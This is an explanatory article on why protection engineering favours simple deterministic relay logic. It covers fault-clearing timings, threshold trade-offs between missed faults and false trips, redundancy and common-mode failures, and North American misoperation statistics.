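# Why protection engineering prefers simple deterministic logic over adaptive algorithms

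## What protection systems do and why they act without asking

Protection engineering is the branch of electrical engineering that deals with disconnecting faulty equipment from a power grid before the damage spreads. Its basic device is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker (a switch that can interrupt very large currents) to open when it detects a fault. A fault is an unintended electrical connection, such as a short circuit between two conductors or from a conductor to earth. Safety systems in refineries and chemical plants work similarly, closing valves or stopping machinery when a pressure or temperature passes a limit. Engineers in both fields call this automatic action a trip. No person approves a trip at the moment it happens, and the engineers responsible for these systems have long preferred simple logic with fixed settings to anything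 that adapts or learns.

Protection is narrower than automation in general. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. Its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes protection systems from control systems. A control system keeps voltages and loadings within set limits, and may switch equipment in or out to do so. A protection system detects a fault or another abnormal condition and disconnects the equipment concerned. A voltage controller works continuously and can correct a small error a moment later, whereas a protective relay may do nothing for years and then have only a few hundredths of a second to determine correctly whether to disconnect equipment.

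### One fault, in milliseconds

*Circuit Breaker Ratings* (Kasztenny and Rostron, 2018) divides the clearing of a fault into steps. The relay takes about one cycle of the alternating current to detect the fault and issue a trip, which is 20 ms in a 50 Hz grid and just under 17 ms in a 60 Hz one. Its output energises a coil in the breaker, and a mechanism pulls the contacts apart, which takes roughly 13 ms in a fast breaker and 63 ms in a slow one. Current continues to flow through an arc between the contacts, and the breaker can put the arc out only when the current next passes through zero, normally half to three quarters of a cycle later.

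A recorded fault in Namibia shows how long these steps can take. On 4 February 2020, one of the three conductors of a 220 kV line short-circuited to earth. The line runs 113.6 km through the Kalahari Basin between the Omburu and Khan substations, and the fault was about 21.6 km from Omburu. *Evaluation of Ultra-High-Speed Line Protection, Traveling-Wave Fault Locating, and Circuit Breaker Reignition* (Shanyata, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the event from recorders that sampled a million times a second. The relay at Omburu issued its trip after 13.87 ms, and the oil-filled breaker there took another 63 ms, for a total of 76.87 ms. The breaker would have finished half a cycle sooner, but the arc went out at one current zero and struck again about a tenth of a millisecond later. At Khan, the relay took 35 ms and a faster, gas-filled breaker took 23.7 ms, so that end was clear after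 58.7 ms.

Protection must clear faults quickly to keep generators in step with the grid, as well as to limit equipment damage. During a short circuit, a nearby generator cannot deliver all the power that its turbine puts in, so its rotor speeds up. After the critical clearing time, removing the fault no longer stops the generator from falling out of step, because the rotor has run too far ahead. Shanyata and colleagues give a critical clearing time of 240 ms for this line with all lines in service.

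If an operator had to approve the trip, the operator's reaction time would add to the time the breaker takes to open. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults could press a button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 ms, or 213 ms after correction for hardware delays. The participants already knew they had to press the button, so this doesn't include the time an operator would need to read any values. Even so, adding the Omburu breaker's 63 ms gives a fault lasting 276 ms, which is past the limit. With Khan's breaker the total would be about 237 ms, just within the limit, but the current has to stop at both ends. These totals also leave no time for dealing with a breaker that fails to open. In that case NamPower, the Namibian utility, allows a standard 120 ms before backup logic trips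 other breakers.

These figures are ordinary for a transmission grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, records six faults within 82 seconds on one 230 kV line in eastern North America. A lightning arrester had failed, and automatic controls kept re-energising the line. The protection cleared each fault in 42 to 66 ms. The first attempt to re-energise the line came about half a second after the first fault, too soon for an operator to have reviewed either that attempt or the trip before it.

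Speed does not explain every case, though. NamPower's slowest backup zone has a deliberate delay of one to three seconds. An operator could press a button within three seconds, but would hardly have time to find out whether to press it.

### Overcurrent, distance and differential protection

Overcurrent protection compares the current with a threshold. An instantaneous element trips with no deliberate delay, while an inverse-time element trips sooner the larger the current. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays* recommends inverse-time relays especially for distribution circuits, the local networks that feed customers, because fault current there depends mostly on the fault's location and hardly at all on which generators are running. The delays also let engineers set the order in which relays trip, which they call coordination. The device closest to the fault operates first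 and everything upstream holds off tripping, as Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026).

On a transmission network, the current at a relay varies with the generators and lines in service, so current alone is a poor guide to a fault's location. A distance element divides voltage by current to estimate the impedance between the relay and the fault. Impedance grows with the length of the line, so a low value means the fault is near. The Omburu–Khan line has an impedance of about 47 ohms. NamPower normally sets a first zone at 80 percent of the line, about 38 ohms, with an immediate trip, and a second at 120 percent, about 56 ohms, with a delay of 400 ms. The first zone stops short of the far end because the estimate has errors, and an immediate trip for a fault on the next line would disconnect the wrong equipment. The 2020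 fault was 81 percent of the way along the line from Khan, just beyond the first zone's nominal reach, but Khan's first zone tripped anyway. This did no harm because the fault was on the Omburu–Khan line.

The 400 ms delay is longer than the critical clearing time, so distance zones alone would be too slow for a fault near the far end. Differential protection avoids this problem by comparing the current at the two ends. In a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other. The relays exchange their measurements, over optical fibre in this case, and trip when the difference exceeds a setting, which for the main element at NamPower is 1.2 times nominal current. This method depends on the communication link, which is one reason to have a backup that uses a different principle. Pasanduka (2013), in a study of settings for a 500 kV line, paired differential protection with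 distance protection as the backup. PJM's *Relay Applications* (2018), training slides from a large American grid operator, presents overlapping zones with primary and backup relays as the normal design.

### The industrial counterpart

A safety function is an automatic action that brings a plant to a safe state when a specified hazard arises. A simple example is the overpressure protection on a pressure vessel, which Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, divide into three parts. Pressure sensors supply the input. A logic solver, usually a programmable safety controller, applies a rule such as "if the pressure exceeds this value, close the valve". A shutdown valve, the final element, carries out the action. An ordinary control system regulates the vessel's pressure from minute to minute, and the safety function acts when that system does not control the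 hazard.

Each such occasion is a demand, and the safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably the function must respond to one. Lundteigen (2026), in the university text *Functional Safety*, stresses that the grade belongs to the individual function, not the whole safety system. For functions that face less than one demand a year on average, SIL 1 permits a failure probability of between one in 10 and one in 100 per demand. Each further level is ten times stricter, down to between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at SIL 4. In her example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 falls within SIL 2. It would fail about once in 200 demands, so if a dangerous pressure arises once a year, the vessel goes unprotected about once in 200 years. A SIL 3 function must also meet stricter requirements than a SIL 1 function on hardware, software (which has its own rules) and working procedures.

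Reaction time is a weaker argument for automatic protection when a hazard develops slowly. A vessel, for example, may take minutes to reach a dangerous pressure. Plants do use people for slower hazards, and Lundteigen counts alarm response procedures as a safety measure that complements the technical ones. The operator's response adds a layer of protection, but the shutdown valve closes whether or not the operator has responded.

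### The decision that people make beforehand

Before a relay trips, an engineer has calculated the fault currents, chosen the settings, compared them with those of neighbouring relays and had them approved. People have therefore authorized the trip in advance for stated conditions, and when those conditions occur the relay trips without further approval. In a process plant, the document corresponding to these settings is the safety requirements specification, which lists the safety functions and their safety integrity levels (SILs). The owner must keep it up to date for as long as the plant runs.

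Relay settings approved in advance are only as good as the study behind them. NERC's standard PRC-027-1 covers the coordination of these settings, but many utilities lack mature processes for it, according to a compliance guide by Patel, Paraiso and colleagues. In a small example from the Namibian fault, NamPower was testing two much faster relays on the line, and they detected the fault in about 1 ms. Their calculations were correct but used a wrong value for the line's impedance, so their impedance-based estimates of the fault's location were off by about 3 km. The error didn't cut anyone's power because NamPower had not yet wired the new relays to the breakers. It did so only after seeing how they performed on a real fault.

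### From moving parts to software

In the first relays, which were electromechanical, the current drove a disc or an armature whose movement closed a contact. Kasztenny and Rostron point out that the inertia of these parts filtered out brief disturbances whether the designer wanted it or not. Solid-state relays, which had electronic circuits instead of moving parts, let designers choose how much to filter. Many had specified operating times of half a cycle, but their security was sometimes a problem. Security is how well protection avoids tripping when it should not, and dependability is how well it trips when it should. Microprocessor relays then displaced solid-state relays.

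In the electromechanical era, engineers had to buy and wire a separate device for each part of a protection scheme, which discouraged elaborate designs. Microprocessors made logic cheap. A user can now combine logic gates, timers, counters, comparators, arithmetic and memory inside one relay, according to *Role of Protective Relaying in the Smart Grid*, a paper by Kazimier, Klecker and colleagues in a working group of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body.

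The same change caused more argument in process plants. Lundteigen recounts that safety logic there consisted of hardwired relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in a safety system at all. Software was harder to understand and verify, its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and it was so easy to modify that a change might introduce new faults unnoticed. But the controllers offered better self-diagnosis and could handle plants too large for hardwired logic. The industry responded by regulating the technology through the standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998.

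### Four kinds of logic

Programmable devices made alternatives to fixed logic possible. Fixed logic has one rule and one set of settings until an engineer changes them, though the quantities it compares may still vary. For example, one of the fast relays that Kasztenny and Rostron describe uses the voltage just before the fault as its reference, so the reference changes with the grid while the rule stays the same.

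Switched logic activates one of several settings groups at a time. Each group is a complete set of settings that an engineer has studied beforehand. Kazimier and colleagues present this as the readily available form of adaptive protection. Engineers normally calculate settings for the highest load, as the worst case, and these settings are not the best for the rest of the year.

In recalculated logic, a program works out new settings in service from the present state of the grid. An engineer has approved the program, but nobody has studied the particular settings it will produce at a given time. The term "adaptive relaying" covers both switched and recalculated logic, so anyone approving a scheme has to check which one it uses.

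Learned logic comes from data. In the process Myklebust and colleagues outline, engineers prepare a data set, a training algorithm tunes a model's parameters, and the engineers test and deploy the result. The specification shapes the model only indirectly, through the examples in the data set.

Myklebust and colleagues list non-deterministic output and lack of explainability as separate challenges of learned logic, and an ordinary neural network can have the second problem without the first. Once training is over and the parameters (the weights) are frozen, the network is a long chain of fixed arithmetic. It is then as deterministic as a distance element, giving the same output every time for the same measurements and stored state, provided that the designer has left out random sampling and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. But nobody can read a million weights and state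 the currents and voltages at which the network will trip.

Engineers often use four words together that describe different properties. Deterministic logic gives the same output for the same inputs, stored state and settings. Fixed logic does not change in service. Simple logic has few parts and few interactions between them. Readable logic has a rule that a person can check in terms of the quantities it acts on, and a system without such a rule is opaque.

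| Example | Deterministic | Fixed | Simple | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overcurrent threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds of programmable gates and timers | Yes | Yes | No | Gate by gate; the whole only with effort |
| Three settings groups, switched by breaker position | Yes | No | Fairly | Yes |
| An overcurrent threshold recalculated hourly from the load by a short formula | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
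| A large trained network with frozen weights | Yes, on the conditions above | Yes | No | No |

Logic learned from data can still be readable. If a training algorithm picks a single current threshold from a file of fault records, the resulting rule is as easy to read as one an engineer picked, although the reasons for the number may be harder to recover.

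## Setting a relay: missed faults against false trips

An engineer who sets a relay's current threshold has to trade missed faults against false trips. A low threshold lets the relay detect weak faults but also makes it trip on harmless surges, while a high threshold avoids those trips but causes the relay to miss some faults.

In the IEEE definitions that NERC uses, dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, and security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. Dependability concerns faults in the zone that the relay protects, and both late and missed trips count against it. Security concerns faults in other zones and all the time when there is no fault. Tripping faster than designed also counts against security, because the relay may disconnect equipment before a relay closer to the fault has acted.

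The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is stricter in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, which defines *security of protection* (1995) as the probability of no unwanted operation under given conditions over a given time. The conditions matter because a calm year without a false trip is little evidence of how a relay will perform in a stormy one. Electropedia's *incorrect operation of protection* (1995) covers both failures to operate and unwanted operations, so a count of incorrect operations combines two kinds of error whose consequences may differ enormously.

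### Reach, sensitivity and speed

Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe the trade-off in the permissive scheme, a common arrangement for protecting transmission lines. The relay at each end trips only if it detects a fault in the direction of the line and receives a signal that the other relay has done the same. Its reach, the impedance up to which it responds, has to extend past the far end of the line and is traditionally set to 120 to 150 percent of the line's impedance. That covers every solid short circuit on the line. But a fault through dry ground adds resistance, which may put the measured impedance outside the reach. The engineer can lengthen the reach to catch such faults, and Pond and colleagues illustrate a case where it is six times the line's impedance. The relay then also responds to faults on much of the surrounding grid.

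At 230 kV and above, a sensitive overcurrent element set at 0.5 A can respond to faults 1,000 miles away. Switching surges and inaccurate current transformers have caused false trips in schemes that use such elements. One compromise is to delay only the most sensitive elements, by 5 to 7 cycles (83 to 117 ms at 60 Hz). This gives relays on neighbouring lines time to clear faults there first, but faults with the highest resistance take longer to clear.

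The signal between the two ends of the line involves the same choice. In a blocking scheme, a relay that detects a fault ahead trips after a cycle or two unless the other end sends a signal to stop it. If the channel fails, a permissive scheme may miss a fault, while a blocking scheme may trip for a fault on another line. Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (*Line Protection*, 2010), who work for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), estimated that a permissive scheme fails to clear 2,562 of every million faults within six cycles, and a blocking scheme 2,122. They estimated that the permissive scheme trips falsely about once in 43 years and the blocking scheme about once in 21. Part of the difference in false trips comes from the channels, because the permissive scheme used microwave and the blocking scheme sent its signal along the power line, which is less reliable.

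Pond and colleagues claim that modern relays let an engineer avoid both missed faults and false trips without compromising on either, while Patel and colleagues hold that nobody can minimize both at once. These claims are more compatible than they sound. Moving the threshold on one measurement only exchanges one error for the other, but adding a measurement can reduce one error with little increase in the other. For example, the engineer can require a drop in voltage as well as a rise in current. The engineer then has to set the voltage threshold too, making it strict enough to exclude conditions that merely resemble faults but loose enough that the relay still trips for the high-resistance faults the engineer wants to catch.

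### The cost threshold

A short calculation gives the best place for the threshold. Let p be the probability that there is a fault in the relay's zone, given everything the relay has measured. Let C_false be the cost of a false trip and C_miss the cost of a missed fault, each compared with making the right decision. A trip is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of not tripping is p × C_miss. Tripping is therefore cheaper when

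(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed fault and a false trip are equally harmful, the relay should trip when a fault is more likely than not. If a missed fault is 20 times as harmful as a false trip, the relay should trip when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. About 95 percent of the trips just above that threshold will be false.

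The harm from either error depends on what happens next. If backup protection clears the fault 400 ms later, C_miss includes only the extra damage and the wider outage. If the breaker recloses automatically after half a second, a false trip may do very little harm. The calculation also assumes the relay decides only once, but a relay can wait a few milliseconds and measure again. Waiting improves the estimate of p but increases C_miss, which rises sharply near the critical clearing time.

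An ordinary relay compares a current or an impedance with a setting and never calculates p. The rule still applies if a higher current always makes a fault more likely, because each value of p then corresponds to some current. To find that current, an engineer needs to know how common faults are. Suppose one in ten of the disturbances that reach the relay is a fault in its zone, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9 before any measurement. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a false trip, the relay should trip once the odds pass 1 to 20. It should therefore trip at any current that is at least 0.45 times as likely in a fault as in a harmless disturbance, which includes some currents that are more likely in a harmless disturbance. If a false trip becomes ten times as harmful, the threshold for p rises to one third, and the current has to be at least 4.5 times as likely in a fault.

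### Why practice leaned towards dependability

Thorp and Wang (2001) state in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* that relay designs favour dependability over the security of the whole grid. *The Advancement of Adaptive Relaying in Power Systems Protection* (2012), a Virginia Tech thesis, links this to spare capacity. As long as the grid could deliver comfortably more power than customers used, it could tolerate losing a healthy line now and then, whereas a missed fault could destroy equipment. In the threshold rule, C_false was small and C_miss was large.

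Each relay protects one component. *Adaptive wide area protection of power systems*, an Iowa State dissertation, describes conventional protection as coordination among stand-alone relays. A relay that measures only its own line cannot account for how its trip will affect the rest of the grid.

A false trip does more harm on a heavily loaded grid, because the power that the line carried moves to other lines, which may then overload and trip as well. A missed fault also does more harm on such a grid, so the threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms. Schweitzer and colleagues report that ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, gives dependability and security equal emphasis in its guidelines.

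The relays themselves are biased against false trips, because designers normally make a relay fail without tripping. In SEL's field data, a relay has a failure that could stop it tripping about once in 100 years, but one that causes an unwanted trip only once in 3,000 years. The preference for dependability must therefore come from the settings and from the way engineers combine relays. At one utility, false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. This fits that preference but is weak evidence for it, because every fault lies inside one relay's zone and outside many others, so there are far more chances to trip falsely than to miss a fault.

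### Combining relays

Suppose a relay has a 1 percent chance of missing a fault in its zone and a 2 percent chance of tripping on a harmless disturbance. An engineer can install several of these relays and choose how many must agree before the breaker opens.

In a one-out-of-two scheme, either relay can open the breaker. The scheme misses a fault only if both relays miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. It avoids a false trip only if neither relay trips falsely, so the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent. In a two-out-of-two scheme, both relays must trip to open the breaker. The chance of a false trip falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, but the chance of a missed fault rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

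With two-out-of-three voting, the scheme fails only if at least two relays are wrong. The chance of a missed fault is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, and the same formula with 0.02 gives about 0.12 percent for false trips. Both are far lower than the 1 percent and 2 percent for a single relay.

The relative costs of a missed fault and a false trip determine which two-relay scheme is better. If 10,000 of 100,000 disturbances are faults in the zone, and a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a false trip, one-out-of-two produces 1 missed fault and 3,564 false trips, which together cost as much as 3,584 false trips. Two-out-of-two produces 199 missed faults and 36 false trips, which together cost as much as 4,016 false trips, so one-out-of-two is slightly better. If a false trip becomes ten times as costly and the cost of a missed fault stays the same, the totals in the original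 units are 35,660 and 4,340, and two-out-of-two is much better.

SEL's estimates show the same pattern. Using two complete permissive schemes, either of which could trip the line, reduced missed faults from 2,562 to 168 per million but made false trips slightly more frequent, from one in 43 years to one in 37. Two-out-of-three voting reduced missed faults to 160 per million and false trips to about one in 1,090 years. The added cost is also fairly low. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that voting costs $28,970 more than the basic scheme, provided that the substation already has the necessary transformers, batteries and communication channels.

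### When relays share a flaw

All this arithmetic assumes that the relays err independently, so that one relay's miss makes a miss by the others no more likely. That is often false. An engineer who miscalculates a setting may enter it in all three relays, and three relays with the same software bug will give the same wrong output. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure.

The table below compares independent relays with relays that share one tenth of their errors. Each relay still has a 1 percent chance of a miss and a 2 percent chance of a false trip.

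| Scheme | Missed faults, independent | False trips, independent | Missed faults, one tenth shared | False trips, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 3.96% | 0.11% | 3.77% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.04% | 1.89% | 0.23% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

The shared errors make missed faults about eleven times as common in the one-out-of-two scheme and four times as common in the two-out-of-three scheme. If the relays shared all their errors, every scheme would perform exactly like a single relay.

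Schweitzer and colleagues found a similar effect. Common-mode failures raised missed faults from 168 to 1,178 per million with two schemes, and from 160 to 1,170 with voting. Most of the increase comes from their assumption that shared setting and design errors would disable the protection at each end of the line for 500 millionths of the time, which alone accounts for 1,000 of the 1,178. They based this figure on a guess that shared errors are about half as common as setting errors in general, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the table shows that even a small fraction of shared errors greatly increases missed faults.

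If two of the three voting relays share a battery, communication channel and instrument transformers, missed faults rise from 160 to 1,464 per million, because one failure can disable both. In the 2003 blackout, a substation monitoring unit lost both of its redundant power supplies to the same rise in ground voltage.

The usual remedy is to pair relays that work on different principles, as with the distance and differential protection on the Omburu–Khan line. Engineers disagree more about whether the relays should also come from different manufacturers. ERCOT's guide generally advises against two identical systems, because both might have the same design flaw. Schweitzer and colleagues reply that manufacturers often buy the same components, and that two sets of instructions lead to more setting errors. They estimate that a pair from one manufacturer misses 168 faults per million and a mixed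 pair misses 174.

That comparison leaves out common-mode failures, which a second manufacturer is supposed to prevent. Elsewhere, Schweitzer and colleagues put shared hardware and software failures at 5 per million at each end of the line. Adding these would raise the figure for a single manufacturer to 178, slightly worse than the mixed pair. The difference is tiny either way, and a company that sells relays has a commercial interest in whether customers think they need a second supplier. Schweitzer and colleagues are more convincing about careful review, since using a second manufacturer doesn't prevent an engineer from entering the wrong line impedance for both relays.

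Voting also limits how different the relays can be. If only one of three relays is sensitive enough to detect a high-resistance fault, the other two will outvote it. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore recommend relays with the same coverage of such faults, but those relays will also miss the same ones.

### Hidden failures

*Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a Virginia Tech report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, established the concept of a hidden failure. This is a defect, such as a failed component, an inappropriate setting or a wrong connection, that nobody detects until another event on the grid makes it start a cascade of outages. Phadke explains in *Hidden failures in electric power systems* that these failures can persist for a long time because they cause no discernible change in the network. They are rare, but can be catastrophic when the grid is under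 stress.

Some early microprocessor relays, built before 1990, had a defect of this kind. Their capacitors drifted in value over the years, which could distort the relay's measurements and cause a wrong operation. Manufacturers found the problem in the 1990s and issued repair bulletins. A utility that automatically compared the readings of its two redundant relays could have noticed a drift in one of them earlier.

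Thorp and Wang show how hidden failures can spread a disturbance through a small network with five buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. A relay correctly trips line 3. The change in power flows exposes the relays on lines 2 and 4 and the relay protecting a generator, so a hidden defect in any of them could now cause a trip. The generator's relay then wrongly trips the generator. This exposes the relays on lines 1 and 2, and line 1 also trips wrongly. Then line 4 trips, and the whole network blacks out.

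Thorp and Wang calculate the probability of such a sequence by multiplying the failure probabilities of the relays that trip wrongly by the probabilities that the other exposed relays do not trip. If each exposed relay had a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly, this sequence, in which three relays trip wrongly and three do not trip, would have a probability of 0.01³ × 0.99³, or about one in a million. But a large network has an enormous number of possible sequences. Thorp and Wang simulated 41,053 different blackouts in a 3,000-bus model of New York's grid and used them to identify the 25 relays whose hidden failures would do the most harm.

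*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, an article from Virginia Tech and Cornell, reports that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of major disturbances from 1984 to 1988. That phrase could cover any kind of involvement, so the figure does not show how often relays made a disturbance worse.

Schweitzer and colleagues disagree that hidden failures are important, concluding that they hardly affect redundant schemes. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Schweitzer and colleagues count setting errors separately, and assign an unavailability of only 10 millionths to hidden failures, against 1,000 millionths for setting and application errors. The Oak Ridge report counts an inappropriate setting as a hidden failure, and by that definition hidden failures are the largest item in SEL's calculation. The measures also differ. Schweitzer and colleagues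 calculate how often one line's protection fails, whereas Thorp and Wang calculate how much customer load the whole grid loses. Adding a relay that can trip the line by itself improves dependability by SEL's measure, but that relay can also trip wrongly during a fault elsewhere on the grid.

### What the engineer fixes in advance

Before the relay goes into service, the engineer fixes what it measures, its threshold or reach, its delay, how many relays must agree and what happens if the communication channel fails. NERC advises basing settings on a range of credible operating conditions, including temporary extreme loads from which the grid can recover. The relay must not trip on these loads. Engineers can test proposed settings in software that checks whether the right relay trips first and whether relays hold off during power swings that the grid can survive. Some schemes can switch between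 blocking and permissive logic in service, but someone must still decide beforehand when each applies.

Other engineers can tell from a relay's settings how its designer weighed missed faults against false trips. A long reach with no delay shows a preference for catching every fault, and a two-out-of-two vote shows a preference for avoiding false trips. If the threshold were a probability of a fault, a reviewer could calculate how much worse the designer considered a missed fault than a false trip. A threshold of 1/21 would imply 20 times as bad, and a threshold of 1/3 would imply twice as bad. To do the same for a current threshold, the reviewer also needs a study of the currents that faults and harmless disturbances produce on that line.

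An engineer cannot tell from a relay's setting alone why it was chosen. According to Pond and colleagues, utilities typically make a relay more sensitive after it misses a fault, then tend to undo the change when it trips falsely several years later. A record of the original reasons would help the next engineer judge whether the false trip was acceptable in exchange for catching more faults. Schweitzer and colleagues complain that many companies have instead replaced their detailed control drawings with electronic settings files that have little or no documentation.

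## Reading the misoperation record

North American utilities and power plant owners report to NERC every quarter how often their protection systems operated and misoperated. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* reproduces NERC's definition of a misoperation, which covers a failure to operate, a late operation and an unnecessary one, with or without a fault on the grid. ReliabilityFirst is one of six regional bodies that oversee reliability alongside NERC, and its area includes much of the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic states.

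The definition applies to the "composite" protection system, meaning all the protection on one piece of equipment taken together. If one of two redundant relays fails but the other trips on time, the owner has no misoperation to report. The record therefore understates how often individual relays fail and leaves out failures that are still hidden.

Owners enter each misoperation and its cause in a database called the Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS). Members of ReliabilityFirst's protection subcommittee review their region's entries every quarter and send back comments. They complain that owners often leave an entry uncorrected, or forget to update it after finding the cause.

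The misoperation rate is a simple ratio:

misoperation rate = misoperations / protection system operations

WECC is the regional body for the western grid. Its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) shows that owners there reported 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the fourth quarter of 2025, a misoperation rate of 4.3 percent. WECC considers that a good result.

### What the denominator omits

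The denominator contains only the occasions when protection operated, so it omits every time a relay measured a disturbance and correctly did nothing, which is most of what a secure relay does. Suppose that for each of the 1,223 operations, relays on ten neighbouring lines also detected the disturbance and correctly did not operate. That would add 12,230 correct decisions, and the 53 misoperations would be 0.4 percent of the total. With a hundred such relays, they would be 0.04 percent. Nobody reports these decisions, so nobody can calculate the real figure. The 4.3 percent is therefore not comparable with the accuracy claimed for a learned detector if that accuracy includes harmless cases.

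Because the denominator is the number of operations, the rate can also get worse when the grid gets better. In the region of the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), which includes New York, New England and part of Canada, the rate rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 12.3 percent in 2024. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) attributes this partly to a fall in operations, probably due to milder conditions, better control of vegetation or investment in equipment. Trimming trees prevents faults, and therefore correct trips, but it doesn't prevent relays from tripping when there is no fault, which accounts for about half of NPCC's misoperations. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the rate would have been 10.9 percent, so the fall in operations explains about a third of the increase. Flooding, repeated misoperations on equipment awaiting correction, and a change in one company's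 reporting criteria explain some of the rest.

ReliabilityFirst finds the same effect in its region, where the misoperation rate is higher in autumn and winter because there are fewer operations. On its 500 kV and 765 kV equipment, the rate has ranged from about 12 to 30 percent, but ReliabilityFirst isn't very concerned because there have been few misoperations.

A rate per piece of equipment would avoid this problem. In 2024, NERC counted 30,014 transmission circuits and 5,832 transformers above 100 kV, and 5,840 conventional generating units above 20 MW. If these were all the equipment the reports cover, the year's 1,085 misoperations would amount to one per item every 38 years. The real interval is probably longer, because these counts leave out other equipment, such as capacitor banks and wind and solar plants.

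### The trend since 2020

NERC's counts give the following rates for the continent and each region. SERC covers the southeastern United States, and MRO is the Midwest Reliability Organization.

| Region | Misoperations / operations, 2020 | Rate, 2020 | Misoperations / operations, 2024 | Rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 1,170 / 18,296 | 6.4% | 1,085 / 19,370 | 5.6% |
| MRO | 257 / 3,054 | 8.4% | 191 / 3,107 | 6.1% |
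| NPCC | 132 / 1,774 | 7.4% | 191 / 1,559 | 12.3% |
| ReliabilityFirst | 204 / 1,878 | 10.9% | 134 / 1,843 | 7.3% |
| SERC | 254 / 5,267 | 4.8% | 250 / 5,703 | 4.4% |
| Texas | 119 / 2,000 | 6.0% | 106 / 2,460 | 4.3% |
| WECC | 204 / 4,323 | 4.7% | 213 / 4,698 | 4.5% |

NERC found that the continental misoperation rate in 2024 was significantly lower than in the previous four years, though elsewhere in the same report it calls the rate "statistically stable". The lower rate overstates the improvement, because more than half of the fall came from an increase in operations. Misoperations were 6 percent below their average for the previous four years, while operations were 8 percent above theirs.

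ReliabilityFirst has better evidence of progress. Its misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024 (NERC's table has 134). Operations also fell, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Protection System Misoperations*, so some of the decline may reflect relays having fewer occasions to go wrong. But since 2020 misoperations have fallen by a third while operations have hardly changed. ReliabilityFirst credits its quarterly reviews and suggests that owners' updates to old protection designs may also have helped.

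NERC published its next edition in June 2026. The American Public Power Association (2026) summarises its findings on generator outages, batteries and data centres, but gives no misoperation rate. The regional figures for 2025 are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the Texas rate rose from 4.6 percent in 2024 to 6.0 percent in 2025. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, projected that MRO's rate would stay near 6 percent, its lowest in six years.

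Small changes in these rates deserve little weight. Texas RE's 4.6 percent for 2024 is 0.3 points higher than the rate calculated from NERC's counts for the same year. In the West, the rate fell from 5.61 percent in 2019 to 4.74 percent in 2020, then rose to 5.22 percent in 2021, according to WECC's *2023 Protection Systems Performance Report*. In 2024 it was 4.55 percent, which WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) describes as the lowest in five years.

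### False trips and failures to trip

WECC separately counts the most serious misoperations, which are failures to trip and slow trips during a fault. There were six of these among the 53 misoperations in the fourth quarter of 2025, which WECC notes is more than in a typical quarter. The other 47, nearly eight times as many, must almost all have been unnecessary trips. A few may have been failures or delays when there was no fault, for example in protection against high voltage.

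Each kind of error needs its own denominator. For failures to trip, the denominator is the number of times protection should have tripped, roughly 1,200. Six failures in 1,200 is about 0.5 percent, so reading the 4.3 percent as the chance that protection fails to clear a fault on time would overestimate that chance more than eightfold. The reports contain no suitable denominator for unnecessary trips.

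WECC considers failures to trip and slow trips more severe than unnecessary trips, because the fault lasts longer than the designers intended and remote protection has to clear it. NERC has tried to allow for such differences with an impact score, which depends on the voltage, equipment type, cause and kind of misoperation. In ReliabilityFirst's region, one misoperation in 2024 scored 0.94 out of 1. Protection failed to trip a generator connected at 345 kV during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. The cause was an error that personnel had left behind after working on the equipment.

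The lowest possible score is 0.3034, so the worst misoperation counts only about 3.3 times as much as the mildest. The earlier threshold examples assumed that a missed fault was 20 times as harmful as a false trip. NERC doesn't present its scores as measures of harm, and an engineer should not use them that way when choosing a threshold.

Misoperations are also common in larger disturbances. NERC analysed 60 transmission events in 2024 that met its reporting criteria, and 34 involved misoperations, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. These figures don't show how many events would have been minor if the protection had worked correctly.

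### The causes

Human performance accounted for 43 percent of misoperations across the continent in 2024. Incorrect settings caused 26 percent of all misoperations, or about 280. Errors left by personnel caused 9 percent, and design errors and logic errors caused 4 percent each.

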